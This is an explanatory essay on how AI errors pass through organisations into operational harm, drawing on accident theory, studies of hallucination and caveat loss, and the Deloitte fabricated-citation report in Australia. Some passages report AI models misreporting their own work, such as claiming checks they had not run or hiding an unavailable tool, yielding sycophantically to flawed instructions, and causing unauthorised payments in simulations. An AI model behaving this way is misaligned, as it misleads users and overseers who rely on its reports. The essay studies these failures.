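# How AI errors pass through organisations and cause operational harm

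## From a wrong output to harm: the stages and the theories behind them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise documents, score risks, draft reports, write software and, increasingly, take actions. All these systems make errors, but a false sentence or a bad score seldom hurts anyone until people copy it into a record, sign the record off, act on it and come to treat it as settled. Operational harm is the injury, loss, wrongful treatment or disrupted service that results from what the organisation then does. Research on how this happens draws heavily on safety science, an older field concerned with how ordinary mistakes inside companies and public bodies lead to explosions, shipwrecks and crashes.

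### Six stages

In an invented case, a factory runs a pump that moves hot water. The manufacturer's manual gives two intervals for replacing the pump's seal, every 4,000 running hours in ordinary use and every 1,000 hours if the water is hot. A maintenance planner asks an AI system to summarise the manual, and the summary contains only the first figure. The planner types 4,000 into the maintenance schedule. The head of engineering signs the schedule, which has six hundred other lines. The fitters work from the schedule, so they don't replace the seal at 1,000 hours. At 1,500 hours one of them reports a damp patch under the pump, and her supervisor replies that the seal has another 2,500 hours to go, so the damp must be condensation. At 2,300 hours the seal bursts, scalds a worker and stops the line for two days.

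The error passed through six stages before it reached the worker. A check is any person, rule or device that could have caught it, and the last column of the table describes a check that works.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What stops the error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output failure | A request, and the material the system works from | A false, unsupported, overconfident or missing result, or a wrong action | The user sees that the result is wrong and discards it |
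| Formalisation | The output | An entry in a record, report, score, policy or code base, with that document's standing | The person making the entry compares it with the source and corrects it |
| Approval | A document, system or proposed action | A sign-off by someone with authority | The approver finds the error and refuses to sign |
| Reliance | An output or a system, approved or not | An action, or a decision to leave something alone | The person about to act weighs other evidence and holds off |
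| Institutional belief | Outputs, past experience and any evidence against them | A settled position that the output or system is right | Someone with the power to reopen the question does so |
| Operational harm | An action that rests on the error | Injury, loss, wrongful treatment or disrupted service | Someone reverses the action, or a safeguard contains it, in time |

Formalisation can hide the source of an output without changing its content. The figure of 4,000 was equally wrong in the chat window and the schedule, but in the schedule it looked like every other figure, and a reader could no longer tell that it came from an AI summary.

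Reliance is different from institutional belief. Reliance is conduct, so the fitter who leaves the seal alone relies on the schedule even if she privately thinks it is nonsense. Belief shows in how the organisation treats evidence against its position. The supervisor used the schedule to explain away the damp patch, which was a reason to doubt the schedule. In *Organizational disasters*, Choo (2008) uses the term "justificationist" for organisations that do this habitually, because they hold their beliefs to be beyond dispute and look for evidence that supports them.

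Real cases often depart from the order in the table. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks itself, may change a pump's settings directly, with no record or sign-off between the wrong output and the harm. Stages also repeat, as when a sister factory copies the schedule and its own manager signs it, so that the figure has two approvals based on the same summary. Approval can precede the output, as when a company clears a summarising tool in January and, because of that clearance, accepts everything the tool produces in June. Belief may also come first. If the factory's managers had long suspected manufacturers of setting short intervals to sell seals, they would have taken the figure of 4,000 as confirmation and had little reason to open the manual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar warning about its own sequence, which concerns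 human extinction. Some steps may happen together, a process may enter at a late stage, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

### Five theories of how accidents develop

The British sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiries into disasters and found that the trouble had usually been building for years. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) draws on inquiries into three disasters; his later study, according to Choo, covered 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Turner called the build-up the incubation period. During it, events pile up that conflict with what the organisation believes. People miss or misread them because their beliefs are rigid, a decoy problem has their attention, the complaint came from an outsider, or they are reluctant to fear the worst. He also held, in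 passages that the retrospective article *Barry Turner* reprints, that one person's mistake rarely makes a disaster without time and the resources of a large organisation. A hierarchy that exists to carry out instructions will carry out a mistaken one in just as orderly a way, and Turner called the result an "anti-task". The pump schedule is a small anti-task because the planner, the head of engineering and the fitters passed the error along to the pump by doing their jobs.

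Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them. But the combination produced misleading readings, and the response the operators had learned in training made matters worse. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces such accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. It is tightly coupled when each step follows the last with no slack to pause, substitute or undo. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can delay or retract a mistaken decision. For AI errors, coupling probably matters more than complexity because it determines how long people have to catch an error. The factory had 2,300 running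 hours, while an agent that resets the pump itself may leave seconds. Perrow classed the Bhopal gas leak in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes, and he thought simple component failures were far more common than the accidents his theory explains.

The best-known image in the field comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move about, and harm usually gets through only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the work. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing, an unworkable procedure or a sign-off sheet with six hundred lines. Designers and managers create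 these conditions, which may lie dormant for years. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, objects that the model treats failure as random. The objection fits the image better than Reason's text, which says that mishaps are far from random and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. But the image is better known than the text. Even *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a survey of how professionals read the diagram, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. A reader who takes this literally will assume that each extra layer adds independent protection, which is wrong whenever a single cause opens holes in several layers together.

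Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that defences which worked at first stop working because managers press for lower cost and workers look for the way that takes least effort. Together, these pressures move practice towards the edge of what is safe. Layers of defence hide the movement, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Its passenger managers let numbers run over, its operations managers pressed for time, and the docking procedure changed. Each department was making a local saving, and none could see what condition the others had left the ship's defences in. An approver who once checked one line in ten, found nothing and gave up checking has drifted in the same way. When people come to accept a known fault because nothing bad has followed, safety researchers call it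 the normalisation of deviance. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which is some evidence that the account is internally consistent, but not that a given company is drifting.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control rather than failure. Engineers, managers and regulators have to set limits on how a system behaves and enforce them, and an accident means that the control was inadequate. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that, if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling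 water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow where it was, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

Some harms begin with a correct output, as with Leveson's reactor, and these are hard to fit into any scheme that begins with a wrong one. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health care model that allocated extra help to high-risk patients and used the cost of their care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model understated their needs, and it would have done so even if it had forecast costs perfectly. This could still be called an output failure, since the score was false as a measure of illness, but the mistake was in people's choice of what to measure.

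### Whether accidents come in chains

Leveson also objects more broadly to explaining accidents as chains of events, and that objection applies to the six stages. An investigator who works backwards from an accident has to choose where to stop, and one who wants somebody to blame tends to stop on finding a suitable person. The pump story began with an AI summary, but it could equally have begun with the manufacturer, who put the hot-water interval in a footnote, or with a manager who had cut the planning staff from three to one.

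The causal links between events are as debatable as the choice of starting event. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the entry, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the other, including a skipped cross-check, a chart whose label did not match the computer's, poor training at the airline and the lack of an international standard. Each is logically sufficient to connect the two events, so an investigator's choice among them may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash.

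Hindsight makes the sequence look more definite than it did to anyone at the time. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The inspectors then returned, decided that the accident had been waiting to happen, and fined the company. Rasmussen thought the triggering event deserved little attention, because if an extra precaution had removed it, something else would very likely have set off the accident later. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker finds even Turner and Reason too mechanical. As Ansell recounts in *Disaster Incubation*, he thinks they still pay too much attention to the broken component. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, alongside a 1930s domino model, and points out that any model's assumptions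 affect how an analysis is done and therefore what it finds.

These are strong objections to using a chain to explain why an accident happened, but much weaker objections to using it as a list of places to look. Reason's advice after an accident was to ask how and why the defences failed, and Leveson's own method is to ask why the controls in place neither prevented nor detected the dangerous change. To answer either question, somebody has to identify where a defence should have been. Here, that means asking whether anyone compared the 4,000 with the manual before it went into the schedule, whether the head of engineering could tell which lines came from an AI summary, and who had the authority to reopen the interval when the fitter reported the damp. The answers do not depend on whether the summary was the root cause, and they would be useful even if the seal had never burst.

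This defence of the chain has a limit. Closing one gap closes only one route, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe of their own sequence. If Rasmussen is right about cost and effort, the pressure that wore away the old check will also act on its replacement.

### Three questions about the evidence

It is also fairly easy to name a missing check after an accident, because there is almost always some check that would have stopped it. A claim about any of the six stages therefore needs testing in three ways.

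The first question is whether anyone has documented the stage in real cases. Inquiries, court records and accident investigations can show that a clerk copied a false figure or that a manager signed without reading, and they often show in detail how it happened. They are much weaker evidence of which conditions caused the outcome. Perrow gives the reason in *Accidents, Normal*: investigators find conditions A and B at the plant that had the accident and blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have caused the accident.

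Another question is whether an experiment has shown that the stage causes people to act differently. Researchers can randomly give some participants a wrong AI recommendation and others none, then compare their decisions. This can show that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other available evidence, is more than an investigator's impression. Experiments work well for stages that take minutes but poorly for institutional belief, because incubation can take years and researchers can't randomly assign companies to trust their software for that long.

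The last question is whether anyone knows how often such errors occur, and answering it requires a denominator. After the accidents at Bhopal and in West Virginia, the US government calculated that the country had seen 17 releases in 20 years with Bhopal's potential for catastrophe. They did not become catastrophes because the wind, the hour or the distance to the nearest houses was different. Someone who read only disaster inquiries would never have learned of most of them. The equivalent for AI would be a count of near misses, meaning errors that someone caught or that did no harm by luck, and of wrong outputs that nobody noticed. After the burst, the factory could probably work out how one wrong interval got into its schedule, but to learn how often that happens, it would have to check the other six hundred lines against the manuals.

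## Which AI errors escape notice

The AI summary of the pump manual gave a real figure but did not mention that there was a second one. The planner would have had to read the manual to find the error, and the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

Users are most likely to miss an AI error when it is plausible, fluent, rare and hard to verify. A plausible error does not contradict anything the user already knows, and a fluent one reads like the correct material around it. When errors are rare, a run of good results has already built trust. A colleague who hands over a tidy, confident memo with references has usually done the reading, so people reasonably take polish as a sign of care. Language models produce polished text whether or not the content is right.

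### Inventions, guesses and omissions

A hallucination is false content that a model produces, such as a court case or software function that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that no code could satisfy or that involved invented tools. The largest models' false answers included version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables, which made them look like documentation. The two oldest models expressed uncertainty in only 4% of their hallucinations, and the three models that hallucinated least did so in 29%.

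A second AI system may not catch such inventions either. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested three AI judges on about 100,000 pieces of code containing deliberate errors. All three judges missed the error in 83.5% of cases where the code relied on an invented software package, compared with about half of cases for other kinds of error. A made-up package name can look exactly like a real one, and only an outside source can confirm whether the package exists. The judges were small models and the errors were synthetic, so these figures do not show how often AI judges miss errors in ordinary use.

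How often models fabricate depends heavily on the task. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about US federal court cases. Models have improved greatly since then, although prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. When models only had to choose references from a supplied list, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that at most 1.2% of their citations matched nothing on the list. Such a low rate makes the remaining errors harder to find, because someone who checks fifty references will more often than not find nothing wrong and might sensibly stop checking.

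A model that lacks an answer can decline to answer or guess, and a guess usually looks like any other answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. Its published net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the published percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows the results of this calculation for the current version and two earlier sets of results from Artificial Analysis.

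| Model | Date and test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial answer | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier in 2026, v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026, v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The error rate fell by about two-thirds within the year, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one, which is what matters to a user who cannot tell a guess from knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer in more than half of those cases. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest figure, 4%. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low figure does not mean that a model knows a great deal.

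Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks suspicious, and a false report makes the job look finished to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a task that needed a web search while its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, it also misreported its own work four times as often, for example by claiming checks it had not run. OpenAI chose these coding tasks to provoke false reports, so ordinary rates should be lower. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

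### Advice without the doubts

An AI may also omit a caveat just when a manager needs it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. In one, labour costs were 15% lower on average at firms that had adopted AI, but those firms may have differed from the rest in size and industry.

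Okumura gave each scenario to four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) with two prompts. One asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Each combination was repeated ten times, giving 480 responses. An AI judge scored them from 0 to 3, and a response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as reverse causation, while a vague "please consider carefully" scored 1.

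Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious under the academic prompt, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% under the practical prompt. Nearly all the cautious practical responses came from a single scenario, whose prompt asked how the company should judge the matter. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or for help in presenting one, and only 1 of their 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this split after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. In a second experiment, a single follow-up message asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and between 73.3% and 100% of the revised responses were cautious.

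The academic prompt explicitly called for causal scrutiny, so the high scores show only that models can be cautious when asked. The figure of 1 in 200 is more informative because it comes from requests that resemble a manager's. However, all the prompts were in Japanese, and all six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 of that model's practical responses blind and agreed with the judge on 90% of them, but did not check the other models this way.

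Okumura also sketches a four-layer cascade that might follow inside an organisation. Recommendations prove wrong, interventions based on them make things worse, untraceable errors accumulate, and finally nobody is accountable and the organisation loses some of its ability to correct itself. Okumura calls the cascade theoretical and did not observe any organisation to test it. The experiment supports only the starting point, which is that the advice arrives with almost no caveats, even before people pass it on and perhaps remove more.

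### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. Training is probably part of the cause, since models learn from people's ratings of their answers and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The error is hard to catch because the person best placed to notice it is the user, who made the original mistake and now sees it confirmed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* gives the example of people who go to court without a lawyer and describe their case in terms of popular misconceptions about the law. It says the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the model builds its answer on the misconception, but it does not measure how often this happens.

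In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models three flawed instructions from management. The first defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. The second required half of the customers who bought bottles to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed at 100%. The third was to invent a plausible cause for an incident so that a report could go out in seven days.

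Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged the flaws in all three scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the first and challenged the others. GPT-5.1 accepted the first, pointed out the impossible arithmetic in the second but tried to make it work anyway, and refused the third. DeepSeek 3.2 Chat accepted all three, and in the incident case proposed firing the whole night shift. Twelve responses, one per model for each scenario, show that the models differ but are too few to give a rate for any of them. The models are also old now, and Anthropic, for example, reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had fallen markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It is still suggestive that three of the four models accepted the first flaw, which was the mildest and the one a busy manager would be most likely to miss.

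Another part of the same study helps explain why bad advice is hard to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30 management problems, each in three versions, from very ambiguous to fully clarified. Clarifying a problem raised the score for keeping to its constraints from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but did not significantly change how actionable the advice looked. The scores came from an AI judge, whose actionability ratings did not reliably track those of 16 practising managers, partly because both rated nearly everything highly. The managers' high ratings are still consistent with the explanation, because they too found almost all of the advice they read ready to use.

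An invented source can also mislead a model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with real or fabricated citations attached. On average, adding either kind of citation increased hallucination. All seven models hallucinated most when a true claim came with a fabricated citation. A false reference that one model puts into a briefing could therefore cause new errors when another model reads it.

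### Reliability apart from average accuracy

Someone who runs a request only once can't tell whether the AI handles it consistently. Suppose two AI agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both have an average accuracy of 80%. The first always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so staff can learn to do those two themselves. The second solves each task in four of its five attempts, so staff can't predict which attempt will fail.

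*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases with twelve measures in four groups. Its main measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. The first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.36.

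Robustness is accuracy after a change of conditions divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The changes include rewording the instruction, altering data formats and making tools fail. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the failures. The last group, safety, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

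Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Every model was inconsistent between runs. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve on the general tasks and got worse in some of the newest models. The evidence is limited to two tests with one agent design each. Models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also now in use, so the trend may have changed.

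Severe failures have become less common in at least some tests. In workplace simulations that OpenAI designed to be treacherous, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models had instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

A system can also get worse after passing its tests because something around it has changed. In an example from *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed, and nothing on the technician's screen looks different. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration that produced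 it, so any change to the model, prompt, documents or tools requires retesting whatever it affects. They also count a correct answer from unsound reasoning as a failure. Users have no reason to notice this kind of failure, and it adds to the record of success on which they base their trust.

### Why fewer errors may not mean less harm

The number of errors that get through is the number of outputs times the error rate times the share of errors that nobody catches. A better model lowers only the error rate.

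OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, reports that in real conversations, 22.0% of responses from the older o3 model and 4.8% from GPT-5 with extended reasoning contained at least one major factual error. If a company checked nine in ten of 1,000 o3 responses and caught every error in those it checked, 22 of the 220 faulty responses would get through. With GPT-5, there would be 48 faulty responses, but 24 would get through if staff checked only half of the 1,000. The number would also be 24 if they kept checking nine in ten but used the system five times as much.

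Even careful people have a reason to check less as errors become rarer. If a check takes ten minutes, finding one faulty response takes about 45 minutes at the older error rate and about three and a half hours at the newer one. A manager who considers only that time will probably cut the checking. Experiments on users are needed to show how much less people actually check.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which, according to OpenAI, users had flagged a mistake. This test is useful, but it gives much less information about errors that nobody noticed, because someone had noticed an error in every one of those conversations.

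Users also cannot safely check only the difficult tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI performance in February 2026 as "jagged" because leading systems did well on some hard problems but failed at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. Someone short of time would naturally check the hard items and skip the easy-looking ones, such as a service interval copied from a manual.

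## How an AI output becomes an official record

An answer in a chat window looks provisional because the question sits above it, many products warn that AI can make mistakes, and the user can ask again. The schedule showed none of this context after the maintenance planner typed in 4,000. It had a column for the interval but none for its source.

An AI output tends to become an official record in small steps, none of which requires anyone to lie or even to be careless by ordinary office standards. Someone pastes an answer into a document or shortens it, and leaves out the source and the doubts because the form has no box for them or the boss wants one page rather than five. Readers then take the letterhead, numbered paragraphs and footnotes as signs that somebody has checked the contents.

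### How the doubts drop out

James March and Herbert Simon described this loss in *Organizations* (1958). They called it uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can hardly judge whether the conclusion is right, so she has to rely on how far she trusts the sender. Organisations need to work this way because nobody has time to reread everyone else's evidence. But trust in the sender is a poor guide when the recipient does not know who or what drew the conclusion. The head of engineering may know from experience that the planner is careful, but he does not know that a language model read the manual for her.

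*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss or weakening of assumptions, doubts, sources and dissent as people and AI systems rewrite an analysis on its way to a decision. In Hill's example, an analyst finds with moderate confidence that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. By the time the finding reaches an executive, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Each edit may have been reasonable, but the executive does not know to ask about the supplier.

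Hill defines the formation–authorisation gap as the difference between the grounds that a sound decision requires and the grounds that the person authorising it can find, understand and challenge. Brevity alone does not cause this gap, because a two-hundred-page report can bury the condition about the supplier that a one-page summary could keep.

The gap is therefore a different problem from opaque AI. Suppose a company's analysts can explain every output of a forecasting model, but the board sees only a ranked list of options. The gap is wide even though the model is transparent. A model that nobody can explain might leave a narrower gap if its test results and known limits reach the board intact. Hill also predicts that adding another human signature will help less than getting the lost caveats to the person who already signs, and that several AI opinions will add little if they share the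 same premises.

Hill's paper is conceptual and contains no data. He accepts that the process is older than AI, and that his theory would be only a useful synthesis if the gap predicted nothing beyond poor analysis and misplaced trust. He suggests that researchers compare successive drafts of a recommendation, record which caveats disappear at each step, and ask the executive which conditions the recommendation depended on. An organisation that keeps its old drafts could do much of this with its own recommendations.

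According to Hill's description of a working paper by McCarthy, Hannigan and Baum (2026), AI-generated claims can gain authority as they move through an organisation's knowledge infrastructure, before anyone has settled whether they are true. In the factory, a buyer might use the 4,000 hours to forecast spare parts, and an accountant might use the forecast to set a budget. Three documents would then agree, and anyone who compared them would find confirmation, although all three relied on the same summary. McCarthy, Hannigan and Baum's theory fits the pump case better than Hill's does, because the summary had already left out the hot-water interval. The figure of 4,000 had no caveat left to lose, yet it still gained authority with each copy.

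*The Appearance of Knowing* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Management Inquiry*, makes the related argument that the appearance of knowledge has become easier to produce with generative AI, so plausible claims circulate "as if warranted". Like the other two theories, this explains how a false claim could come to be accepted, but showing how often this happens would require a different kind of evidence.

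### One text, a hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured some of the loss by relaying a text through copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash. They asked the first copy to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave its output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, continuing for 100 relays. They then asked the model to present the resulting text to a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

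One of the texts was an invented 195-word news article about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 trackable details, of which 8.8 survived on average. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the text settled at about nine details and eventually about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations, most percentages and the hedges largely disappeared, and half the hedged language was gone after one relay. Rewriting the text for a human reader restored almost nothing that had been lost.

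The article also reported that a councilman had voted against the plan and warned that it would go over budget. When people read a relayed version and answered questions about it, 78% got the cost right and 1% could identify the councilman. This is much the same kind of loss as in Hill's example, since the decision and the price were passed on but the identity of the person who objected was not.

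In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts that presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, in tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 relays they had all converged on about 4.4. The tentative texts had become bolder and the boldest ones milder. For an organisation, this means that weak and strong findings end up sounding alike, and readers can no longer use the wording to judge how good the evidence is.

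About 200 people took part in the reading test for each type of text. After relaying, the average credibility rating on a seven-point scale rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text about sweeteners and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. However, they were no more willing to use sweeteners, so higher credibility may not change what people do.

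The loss of facts and the gain in credibility occurred in different texts. Readers of the relayed library article answered 42% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and rated the relayed article as less informative, so they could apparently tell that something was missing. Similarly, when a text setting out three perspectives on data privacy was relayed, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and readers rated the result as less fair to different points of view.

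### Three or four handoffs

Some kinds of detail disappear so early in the chain of 100 that the findings are still relevant to an ordinary office, where a report might pass through three or four hands. The table shows how much of each kind of detail would remain after four relays if the loss continued at a steady rate. The calculation uses the half-lives that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured, meaning the number of relays until half the details of that kind had gone.

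| Kind of detail | Half-life, in relays | Left after four relays |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and claims | 1 | 6% |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | 1 to 3 | 6% to 40% |
| Vote counts, dates and people's names | 7 to 57 | 67% to 95% |
| Places, organisations, sums of money and quantities | Over 100 | Over 97% |

These figures are rough because the real loss was fast at first and then slowed. The top row is also based on the library article, which contained only two hedges and three claims, so the 100 runs are reliable evidence of what happened to those phrases but not of what would happen to hedges in general.

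The findings on tone and credibility are harder to apply to offices. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored assertiveness only at every tenth relay, and their readers saw either the original or the final version, so neither result shows what would happen after three handoffs. People in an office can also open the original, call its author, or remember that the finance director always asks about suppliers. The experiment also told the model to pass on "the important parts", which encouraged it to cut. Telling it to keep every condition and doubt might have preserved more of them, but the experiment used the same wording throughout.

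One result suggests that a single handoff can change the main emotion of a message. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed a social media post by someone anxious about a new job. After 100 relays, 96% of the texts still read as mainly anxious. After one more step, in which the texts were rewritten for a human reader, only 27% did, and most of the others had become hopeful. A personal post is very different from an engineer's warning about a damp patch, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over. If it does, a single rewrite into a cheerful summary for management could lose the warning.

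### The book that did not exist

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited sources that do not exist. Officials later released much of the correspondence under freedom of information law, so readers can trace almost step by step how the errors entered the report.

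In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explains that DEWR had agreed to let it use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format the draft citations, which it regarded as publishing tasks. This comes close to Hill's warning about permission for a limited use silently becoming authority for a wider one. An AI that completes a citation is supplying facts, which goes beyond the clerical work of formatting footnotes.

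The report attributed a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written no such book. It appeared in six footnotes, with page numbers such as 47–9 and 112–15. Page numbers make a citation more credible because readers assume somebody consulted the book. The book had already appeared in the second footnote of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a statement of assurance published in June. The final report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

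At least two checks took place before publication. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of footnote problems on 1 July. She had found broken web links and described them as formatting issues. The invented book had no link, so testing links could not have exposed it. In its letter, Deloitte says that its staff reviewed the AI's output under the firm's policies and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the correspondence does not show what the reviewers did.

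An academic noticed the false references and told a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, who contacted Deloitte and DEWR on 22 August. Deloitte told DEWR that day that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report.

Deloitte replaced all six references to the invented book with one real chapter that Burton Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams about social security with her real article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. There may be an innocent explanation, that the draft citations were right and the AI garbled them. That fits a third case, an article by Terry Carney, where the journal, volume and issue were correct and only the title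 was wrong. It is less convincing for the Adams article, whose title, journal and year were all different. If Deloitte had based a sentence on a particular source, it would hardly have needed to cite one on another subject afterwards. The early drafts would probably show whether the original citations were correct.

DEWR then checked the references one by one. Some of the faults it marked were trivial, such as a misspelt name or an old date, but others were sources that its staff could not find at all. Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, and the report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another corrected version on 3 February 2026. In a letter listing the September changes, Deloitte said that the methodology now recorded the approved use of AI on the computer code, but it mentioned no similar addition about the tools used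 on the citations.

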